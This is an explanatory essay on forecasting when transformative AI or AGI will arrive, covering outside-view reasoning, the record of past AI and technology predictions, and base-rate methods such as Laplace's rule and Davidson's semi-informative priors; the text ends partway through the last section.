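# Using the outside view and expert disagreement to set timelines for transformative AI

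## What the outside view is and what is being forecast

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will transform society differ by decades, even among experts. Some forecasters take what psychologists call the outside view, which starts from how similar developments turned out in the past. Others take the inside view, which starts from an argument about how this technology works and where it is heading. The distinction goes back to a project to write a school textbook.

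In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down, privately, how long a finished draft would take. He recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He next asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox rated it a little below average.

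The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody used the book.

Fox had given two very different forecasts of the same project in one meeting. His written estimate was an inside view, a forecast based on the causes and steps of the case itself, such as how many chapters were done, how many remained, and how fast the team was working. His later answer was an outside view, a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out, setting aside the particulars of this one. Those past cases are the reference class, which here was teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch. An outcome's base rate is how often it occurred in the reference class, so the base rate of failure was 40%. Fox already knew how those teams had fared when he wrote his first estimate, but it had not occurred to him that this was relevant.

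The eight years matched the outside-view forecast, but Kahneman calls its accuracy "surely a fluke" and does not count it as evidence for the method. The forecast relied on one man's recollection of a few teams, which is a poor sample. The general case for the outside view is only that the base rate of a well-chosen reference class gives a sensible starting point, which a forecaster then adjusts for what is known about the case at hand.

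### From the planning fallacy to reference class forecasting

Kahneman developed the theory with his colleague Amos Tversky. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department published as a paper in 1979, named the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take the "planning fallacy". They attribute it partly to the way small risks add up. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike happens, the weather holds, and so on. If there are twenty such risks, each independent and 5% likely, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A planner who considers the risks one at a time finds each unlikely and expects to finish on schedule. Completion times for past buildings already include such delays, whatever caused them.

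Kahneman and Tversky did not propose throwing away the expert's own impression. Their procedure blends it with the record, in proportion to how predictable such outcomes are:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. It is 0 if the expert's impressions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, while books of that type average 4,000. The editor thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, which gives a ρ of roughly 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. So even the first version of the outside view combined the class average with the expert's own estimate, and the main difficulties were choosing the class and estimating ρ. Kahneman and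 Tversky also said that nobody had yet tested the procedure systematically.

The 1977 report called the two approaches "internal" and "external." The present names became standard with Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which argued that decision makers neglect the statistics of the past because they treat each problem as unique. (Lovallo, in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*, credits himself and Kahneman with coining the terms, but Kahneman credits himself and Tversky, so their origin is unclear.) Writers have since stretched both terms to cover other contrasts, and some people would like to drop them as a result, according to *Inside vs outside view*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. The narrow, original sense is the one that matters for base rates.

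The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a routine for large construction projects. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reported that rail projects had cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and roads 20.4% more, with no improvement over seventy years. His method, reference class forecasting, has three steps:

1. Identify a reference class of past, similar projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
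2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class from reliable data.
3. Place the new project in that distribution to get its most likely outcome.

The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, and its first recorded use came that October, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had a base cost of £255 million and had added £64 million for contingencies and optimism. Reviewers instead calculated the increase from the record of past rail projects, without using any details of the route or the contractor. They found that the budget had to be 40% above the base cost, or £357 million, for an even chance of staying within it, and 57% above, or £400 million, for an 80% chance.

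Trams are a favourable case because people have built many railways. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a reference class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the method may miss unprecedented outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky listed the date of a cure for leukemia among "essentially unique" problems, where an expert must rely almost entirely on the particulars of the case. They added that long-range forecasts always lack directly relevant data, because the cases one would need are also in the future. Changing the question sometimes helps, because two inventions may have quite comparable cost *overruns* even when their costs are not comparable.

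They also addressed the objection that a method which pulls every estimate toward the average will almost never predict an exceptional event. They accepted this, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional events only by wrongly predicting many others. That is a good reply for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but it is less reassuring when there is only one event to forecast and missing it would do great harm.

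### A timeline is a distribution

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a defined level of AI arrives. It describes a forecaster's beliefs better than the single year people often give as a forecast. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Two forecasters can have the same median but assign different probabilities to arrival by every other date.

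The research organisation Epoch AI compared two forecasts from 2022 that come close to this. One is the aggregate forecast of users on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the other is by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for an influential model of AI timelines.

| | Chance by 2030 | Median | Year by which the chance reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 29% | 2039 | 2193 |
| Cotra | 15% | 2040 | 2077 |

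The medians are a year apart. Yet the Metaculus users gave about twice Cotra's probability to arrival by 2030, and also left far more room for a wait of more than a century. Someone deciding what to prepare for by 2030 would want the first column, and someone planning a pension system might want the last. (Epoch AI had to interpolate some values in its comparison, and the two forecasts did not use quite the same definition of advanced AI, so the table illustrates the point better than it measures the disagreement.)

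A median can also be conditional. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked a standing panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level ability across cognitive work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Supposing that this happens, the median year was 2050. It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". But half of 80% is 40%. On these figures the overall chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s, if one interpolates between the median and the panel's 75% point of 2065. (This is rough, because medians of separate answers need not multiply exactly.)

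The forecast also depends on how researchers build the curve. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected three points from each respondent in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for example the years by which the respondent saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event. They fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, through each person's points and averaged the curves. A gamma curve always rises to 100% eventually, so a respondent who thinks the event may never happen can only express that as a very long tail.

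### What the forecasts are about

Forecasters use at least four targets, and the names sound more interchangeable than they are.

| Target | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI (TAI) | AI changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
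| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |

TAI is defined by its effects on the world, while AGI, HLMI and FAOL are defined by what machines can do. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to consider whether the machines were feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt them. AGI leaves out physical work, but HLMI ("every task") and FAOL ("every occupation") include it. HLMI and FAOL also have a condition on cost, which the definition of AGI lacks.

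AGI is the most loosely defined of the four terms, and its meaning varies by source. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet the charter's definition years before it met the institute's, because the institute's requires success in every occupation it covers.

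*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates three stages: a capability exists somewhere, organisations deploy it widely, and society measurably changes. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists mostly forecast the third, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. The time between stages is also uncertain. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

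The targets don't have a fixed order. HLMI should not come before AGI in the plain sense, because machines that can do every task can do every cognitive task. But that order can fail if a definition requires a product on the market, since a laboratory might have the capability and not sell it. TAI could come before AGI if narrower systems changed the economy enough, or long after it if adoption were slow. HLMI and FAOL seem to be almost the same event, yet researchers answering the same survey have put them more than sixty years apart.

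Two recent forecasts show how this complicates comparison. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Six months earlier, the expert panel's conditional median for AGI was 2050. Some of the 23-year gap must come from the different targets, since automating research inside one company is narrower than using a commercially available product to outperform strong professionals in every desk job. Some may reflect what happened between the two forecasts, and some is surely disagreement, but the dates alone do not show how much each contributes.

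### Scoring a forecaster

When two forecasters mean the same thing and still disagree, it would help to know which has been more reliable. One test is calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen.

People tend to make their ranges too narrow when they estimate unknown quantities. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value, but it typically fell outside more than 25% of the time instead of about 2%. Weather forecasters' ranges for the next day's temperature, by contrast, were about as reliable as the forecasters claimed, which Kahneman and Tversky put down to repetition and prompt feedback.

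Calibration alone is a weak standard, so forecasters also use the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If someone gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.09, so the score is 0.065. A second person who says 50% both times looks perfectly calibrated, since one of the two events happened. But this person's score is 0.25, which is much worse, because the forecasts did not distinguish between the two events.

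Both measures need many resolved forecasts, but transformative AI will arrive only once, if at all. Suppose one person gave it a 15% chance by 2030 and another gave it 29%. If 2030 passes without it, they score about 0.02 and 0.08. The lower score would be weak evidence of better judgment, since both thought arrival unlikely. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasters' judgment can be checked only indirectly, through old predictions about technology and recent forecasts of smaller steps in AI.

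### The two questions

One question is how much weight to give base rates relative to technical arguments about AI. A general preference for the outside view is not enough to answer it, because people disagree about which past cases AI resembles and the technical arguments may contain information that no past case does.

A forecaster also has to decide what to do when experts disagree. Clearer definitions would remove some of the disagreement, but Sarma and colleagues find that much of it remains even among people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data. A forecaster might average the experts' estimates, follow the expert with the best record or the most convincing argument, or treat the spread of estimates as a reason to be less certain. These choices can lead to very different timelines.

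## How past predictions about technology and AI turned out

Researchers have been predicting when human-level AI would arrive since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed without it. Sceptics often cite these failed predictions as a reason to think that today's are also too early. The strength of this argument depends on who made the old predictions, how people later collected them, and whether forecasts of other technologies went wrong in the same way.

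### The first AI predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after Simon's prediction. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

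The mathematician I. J. Good gave more precise dates and kept revising them. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for machines able to tackle the hardest problems of science. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimate had moved from 1979 to 1994, though he was not describing quite the same machine each time.

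Luke Muehlhauser (2016), a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, read many of these predictions in their original context. He concluded that the optimism was real but that people commonly exaggerate it. Simon, for example, went on to list jobs in which humans would keep their greatest comparative advantage, including some manual and service work, so Muehlhauser doubts that he had anything like HLMI in mind. (The sentence itself is hard to read more modestly.)

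The most extreme quotation of the period may have been made up. In 1970 a *Life* magazine reporter, Brad Darrach, quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and another researcher complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky later said that he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who expected it to take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, so it is unclear what he expected in 1970.

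This optimism may not have been typical, since most early AI papers gave no dates and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At a 1961 panel, McCarthy and Minsky tried and failed to talk John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, out of his scepticism. The earliest survey Muehlhauser knew of, from 1972, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within twenty years, 32% said twenty to fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty.

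The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the most substantial early critique in 1965. Muehlhauser expected it to be weak but was impressed, and he reports that *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) also credited Dreyfus with being right on many counts. Muehlhauser, who already knows how the predictions turned out, guesses that if he had studied the question in the 1960s, he might have believed the optimists after fewer than fifteen hours but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after forty.

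He also questions the idea that AI researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied specialists' decisions in narrow fields. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992, all based on trends in computing power. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984 to warn their colleagues against another round of inflated expectations. So the famous failed predictions come mainly from a handful of people between roughly 1956 and 1973.

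### The database of AI predictions

Anecdotes like these cannot show how predictions are distributed. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range or the median of a group of experts' estimates.

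The predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years, but many fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise helped. They thought this unsurprising, because people become good at judgments when they get quick feedback, and AI forecasters get almost none.

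They also tested the popular idea that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date for AI within five years of their expected death.

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data contained no column for expertise. It did have a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of, say, a model or a philosophical argument. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers could count as an expert. Good, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong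 regrouped the data by the predictors' backgrounds:

| Group | Put AI 10–25 years ahead | Put AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, but this does not show that any of them is more accurate, because none of the predictions has come true and people who think AGI is near may be more likely to work on it. Armstrong thought every group except "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though he called the data "incredibly sparse".

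AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes the collection after Grace's research group reviewed all of it. The group removed a few large surveys that had been counted as single predictions, along with duplicate forecasts and other problem entries, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. The six from before 1980 all put AI less than 30 years away, which was the median wait. If early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of that would be 0.5^6, or 1.6%. Otherwise, predictions from before and after 2000 gave similar waits. This is only weak support for the idea that AI always seems a couple of decades away, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

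AI Impacts also compared these public statements with surveys of similar people. About half the surveys gave later dates, and the difference was on the order of a decade. People who volunteer a prediction probably have something exciting to announce, whereas surveys also reach people who would otherwise have kept quiet. The public predictors also aren't a varied group, since Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011–2012.

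### Scoring forecasts of other technologies

Far more predictions have come due about technology in general than about AI. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored about 300 forecasts for the US Defense Department. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), by a member of the same team, covered forecasts from 16 official and research reports that looked at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from writings of the 1990s, including a novel.

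| Study | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Judged good, and happened by 2000 | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | Happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | Happened close to the predicted year | 36% |
| Kott and Perconti | A working system existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring rules. Fye et al. and Mullins both counted a forecast as correct if the event missed the predicted date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003, but failed if it came in 1995. Kott and Perconti asked ten senior Army scientists whether the technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a tested prototype, so forecasts of technologies that arrived early still counted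 as correct. Predicting whether something will exist by a distant date is much easier than predicting when it will first appear.

In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti report an accuracy of 76% or better and argue that such forecasts can guide research planning. They left out statements too vague to judge and removed the forecasters' caveats, turning "X is possible if research goes well" into "X will be available". Their figure also doesn't account for important technologies that nobody predicted, an omission they call a profound limitation.

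The statistics do not show that expert judgment beats an uninformed guess, although Mullins reported that every forecasting method did. Experts succeeded in 10 of 58 cases, or 17%, while a random guess would succeed 21% of the time by Mullins's calculation. The test started from the assumption that each method was at least as good as guessing, and the experts' results were not bad enough to reject it. That does not show that experts do better than guessing. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 49% of the time, clearly above chance.

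Trend forecasts beat expert forecasts by 49% to 17%, but this comparison mixes up the forecasting method with the difficulty of the questions. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, and half the trend forecasts came from one set of United Nations population projections. Cities grow fairly steadily, which makes their populations easier to project. The RAND panel had to foresee developments like "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases, and Mullins's team struggled even to work out what some of the panel's forecasts meant.

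Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, and so did Fye and colleagues. This is evidence against the belief that technology forecasters are always too optimistic. However, Mullins could measure the size and direction of an error only for events that had happened, so the calculation excluded forecasts of things that still do not exist, which may be the most over-optimistic.

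Muehlhauser had commissioned the Mullins study. His notes on the Open Philanthropy website advise against drawing any major conclusion from it, because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast that certain space antennas would be in place in 1985 counted as a failure because they were already there in 1972. A forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990 failed because the share had reached 55% in 1985. (It was 58.5% in 1990, so the forecast was not far off.)

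Three studies found that forecasts about computing were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright found that about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts were right, against fewer than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti's forecasts averaged 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. Fye and colleagues found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest, but could not explain the difference from their data. Albright attributes the difference to the steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing already had in 1967. If that is right, the advantage applies to forecasts that follow such a trend, and may not extend to a forecast of when machines will think like people.

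### Why the long-range record is hard to read

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better studies and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from past forecasting exercises. Many forecasts are too vague to score. For example, the 1964 RAND panel expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which could be judged right or wrong depending on whether a chess computer counts. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There is also usually no simple benchmark from the time, such as a straight-line projection, to show whether the questions were hard.

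The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts for probabilities on clearly defined political and economic questions. He measured only a small drop in accuracy on longer-range questions, although people often cite his work for the claim that expert accuracy falls toward chance about five years out. Experts' probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on questions one or two years ahead and about 16 points on questions mostly three to five years ahead. Experts also became somewhat worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Very few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published these results in 2005, so his data can't be used to estimate how far accuracy falls over the decades that matter for AI timelines.

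In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, looked at how well people had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI. He worked with the consultancy Arb Research, which scored old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky reported on his blog, Cold Takes, that Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time, while Heinlein was closer to 35%. He judged the record of futurists to be "fine". One striking success was Asimov's 1964 prediction that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books.

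The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict later that year. He took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people whose record he already knew. Of their predictions that were concrete enough to score, about one in ten came true at best. He thought the worst futurists applied one big idea, such as exponential growth in computing, to subjects they barely understood. He argued that people with detailed knowledge of a field did better, and he took the overall record as a reason to distrust current efforts to plan for the far future.

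Karnofsky's and Luu's results conflict less than their verdicts suggest, because they scored different people and used different standards for a near miss. A share of correct predictions also means little unless we know how bold the predictions were. Being right half the time would be impressive for surprising inventions decades ahead but poor for safe bets. At most, Karnofsky's evidence shows that thoughtful people can sometimes predict what is coming, not that they can predict when. *Futurism’s Track Record*, an informal review of older predictions, describes futurists as fairly accurate about what will be feasible but says they often expect it too early.

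### Testing trend extrapolation

A forecasting rule is easier to test than a human forecaster because researchers can apply it to past data. In a hindcast, a researcher takes a long series, such as the yearly cost of solar panels, fits the rule only to the data up to some year, and uses it to forecast the later years. Repeating this from every possible starting year, for many technologies, gives thousands of forecasts that can be scored immediately.

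*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules for forecasting costs across 62 technologies. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, did best. A generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind. The two laws give almost the same forecast because production tends to grow exponentially. If cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production, and x grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to e^(−wgt), which falls by a constant percentage each year.

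Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, worked out how wrong such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so that each year's change is the average trend plus noise. In the simplest version, where the noise in one year is unrelated to the noise in the next, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

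where K is the typical size of the yearly noise, τ (tau) is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ term is noise that builds up after the forecast. The τ²/m term comes from having misjudged the trend itself, and over long periods it dominates. With yearly noise of 10% and twenty years of data, a five-year forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.3 and a twenty-year forecast by about 1.9. When Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts on 53 technologies, using a version that allows for correlated noise, the errors had roughly the predicted spread. Few other long-range methods come with tested error bars. But they had kept only technologies that were clearly improving, so the result does not cover those that stalled.

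Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared trend models directly with experts in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*. For six energy technologies, they compared experts' past forecasts of 2019 costs with the forecasts that the models would have produced from data available at the time. This was a fairer comparison than the one in Mullins's data because both sets of forecasts answered the same questions. The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often, and their medians were closer. Yet both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost every technology, whereas the famous failed AI predictions overestimated it.

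The difficulty in forecasting AI timelines is choosing what to extrapolate. A hindcast can support a forecast that computing will reach a certain price by a certain year, but it cannot show how much computing is enough for AGI. Forecasters in the 1970s and 1980s who used computing trends had to estimate that amount themselves, and they based it on estimates of the brain's computing power.

### How often trends jump

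Extrapolation also fails if progress suddenly leaps ahead of its trend. In a project they summarised in 2020, researchers at AI Impacts looked for such leaps in just under forty historical trends. They measured each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. If a record had been rising by one unit a year and an invention raised it by fifty units at once, that counted as a fifty-year leap.

"Discontinuous progress in history: an update" identifies ten events that each clearly advanced a technological trend by more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons did this in 1945 for explosive power per unit of weight, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable did it in 1858 for the time needed to send a message across the ocean. Others involved ship size, bridge spans and the temperature at which materials superconduct. About a third of the trends studied had at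 least one large jump.

That proportion is too high to use as a base rate for technology in general. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain a jump, and some of the trends covered centuries, so the chance of a jump in any given year was far smaller. Large jumps do happen, though, and someone extending a trend should allow a small chance of one. The count can't be used to judge whether AI is especially prone to them.

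### "AI predictions have always been too early"

By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions of human-level AI in Armstrong and Sotala's database had passed, and all 15 had proved too early. A prediction of 2060 can prove too late only if human-level AI arrives before then. Until such AI arrives, every failed prediction of its arrival date will have been too early, however good or bad forecasters are on the whole.

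For the same reason, the failed predictions are weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Good's guess of 1978 is wrong whether it arrives in 2030 or 2130, so the failure of that guess does not help to tell which date is more likely. Simon's chess prediction had been wrong for 29 years in 1996, but that was a poor guide to the following year, when a computer beat the world champion. Decades of research without success may still be a reason to lower the chance of success in the next year, but that argument depends on the effort and time spent, and would hold even if nobody had made a prediction.

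Eminent researchers gave confident dates for AI with little to support them, and the most optimistic were wrong by decades. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain of any AI date. If people tend to say "about twenty years" whatever the state of the field, then hearing it again is hardly evidence for twenty years, or for fifty. In that case ρ, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes in Kahneman and Tversky's formula for correcting intuitive forecasts, is close to zero, and the forecaster should fall back on the average for the class. Moving every date back by a standard delay would be justified only if forecasts had a stable bias, and the evidence does not show one. The six earliest AI predictions were too short, Mullins's forecasts were off in both directions, and the energy forecasts were too pessimistic.

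The record of past predictions looks more one-sided than it was because some predictions are repeated more than others. Writers still repeat the *Life* quotation that Minsky disowned, but few mention that about 42% of the computer scientists surveyed in 1972 expected to wait more than fifty years for human-level AI. Sceptics' failed predictions also get less attention. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could not translate between languages because translation needs intuition, but machine translation is now routine. The only adjustment for this selection with some data behind it comes from AI Impacts, which found that public statements predict AI about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people do. That is a reason to prefer surveys to public statements, but it does not show that the surveys are right.

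Whether a current forecast deserves more trust than Simon's depends on its reasons. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", which needs an idea nobody has had yet. People can often predict grind, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala give as an example of insight. A forecast based on computing trends is only as reliable as its argument that the remaining progress will be grind, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasters never made that argument.

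More recent predictions about narrower abilities have been too early in some cases and too late in others. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares predicted dates for AI milestones with the actual dates. AI was predicted to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 but had not done so when the table came out. It was predicted to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026 and did so in 2021. Making every predicted date later would have improved the Angry Birds forecast but made the programming forecast worse.

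## Estimating the chance of AGI from base rates

Seventy years of AI research have not produced AGI. That is evidence about how hard the problem is, regardless of what anyone predicted, and formulas can turn it into a probability. The simplest formula uses only the number of years without success, but it works badly for AGI. The best-known base-rate forecast is an attempt to fix it.

### Laplace's rule of succession

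The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely someone should think a sunrise tomorrow is if they know only that the sun has risen every day so far. Dividing successes by trials gives 100% even after only two sunrises, which is far too confident. For AGI, the same division gives zero, and would keep giving zero until someone built it.

Laplace instead assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p. Before seeing any evidence, he treated all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For AGI, a trial can be a year of research. If a year's chance of success is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1−p)^n, so after n failures each value of p gets a weight proportional to that. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 turns them into (n+1)(1−p)^n. The chance of success in the next year is the average of p under these weights:

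∫₀¹ p (n+1)(1−p)^n dp = 1/(n+2)

For a record of s successes in n trials, the same reasoning gives (s+1)/(n+2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. This is the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Most accounts date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failed years, and the rule gives a 1/72 chance, or 1.4%, for 2027. The chance of failure in all of the next ten years is the product of the yearly chances of failure, 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

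In 1956, with no failures yet, the rule would have given a 1/2 chance of AGI in the first year and a 10/11 chance (91%) within ten years. Anyone at Dartmouth could have known that the first-year estimate was too high, because ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. Since the rule lowers its estimate only when attempts fail, an estimate that starts so high will still be too high after 70 failures, even though it does not look absurd.

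The early estimates also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials, although nothing about AI research makes a year a more natural unit than a month. This problem is less serious than the optimistic start, and it fades as failures accumulate. Counting in months today would move the ten-year figure only from 12.3% to 12.5%.

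### Davidson's four inputs

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, keeps Laplace's repeated trials without assuming total ignorance. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and learns each year how many researchers and how much computing power went into AI, and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what AI can do. He asks what chance this person should give to AGI by some later year. His definition of AGI also requires that the programs cost no more than a human doing the same work.

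The answer depends on four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. It expresses how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it. Laplace's rule has N = 2.
- The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that first estimate. The higher it is, the less each failure changes the estimate. Laplace's rule has v = 1.
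- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The trial definition says what counts as one attempt, such as a year, a certain amount of research or a certain amount of computation.

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(N + n/v). With one virtual success this is simply 1/(N+n), and the cancelling that worked for Laplace's rule works again. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

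m/(N + n + m − 1)

For the ten years after 2026, n is 70 and m is 10. The table compares the result with what the same formula would have given for the field's first ten years, when n was 0.

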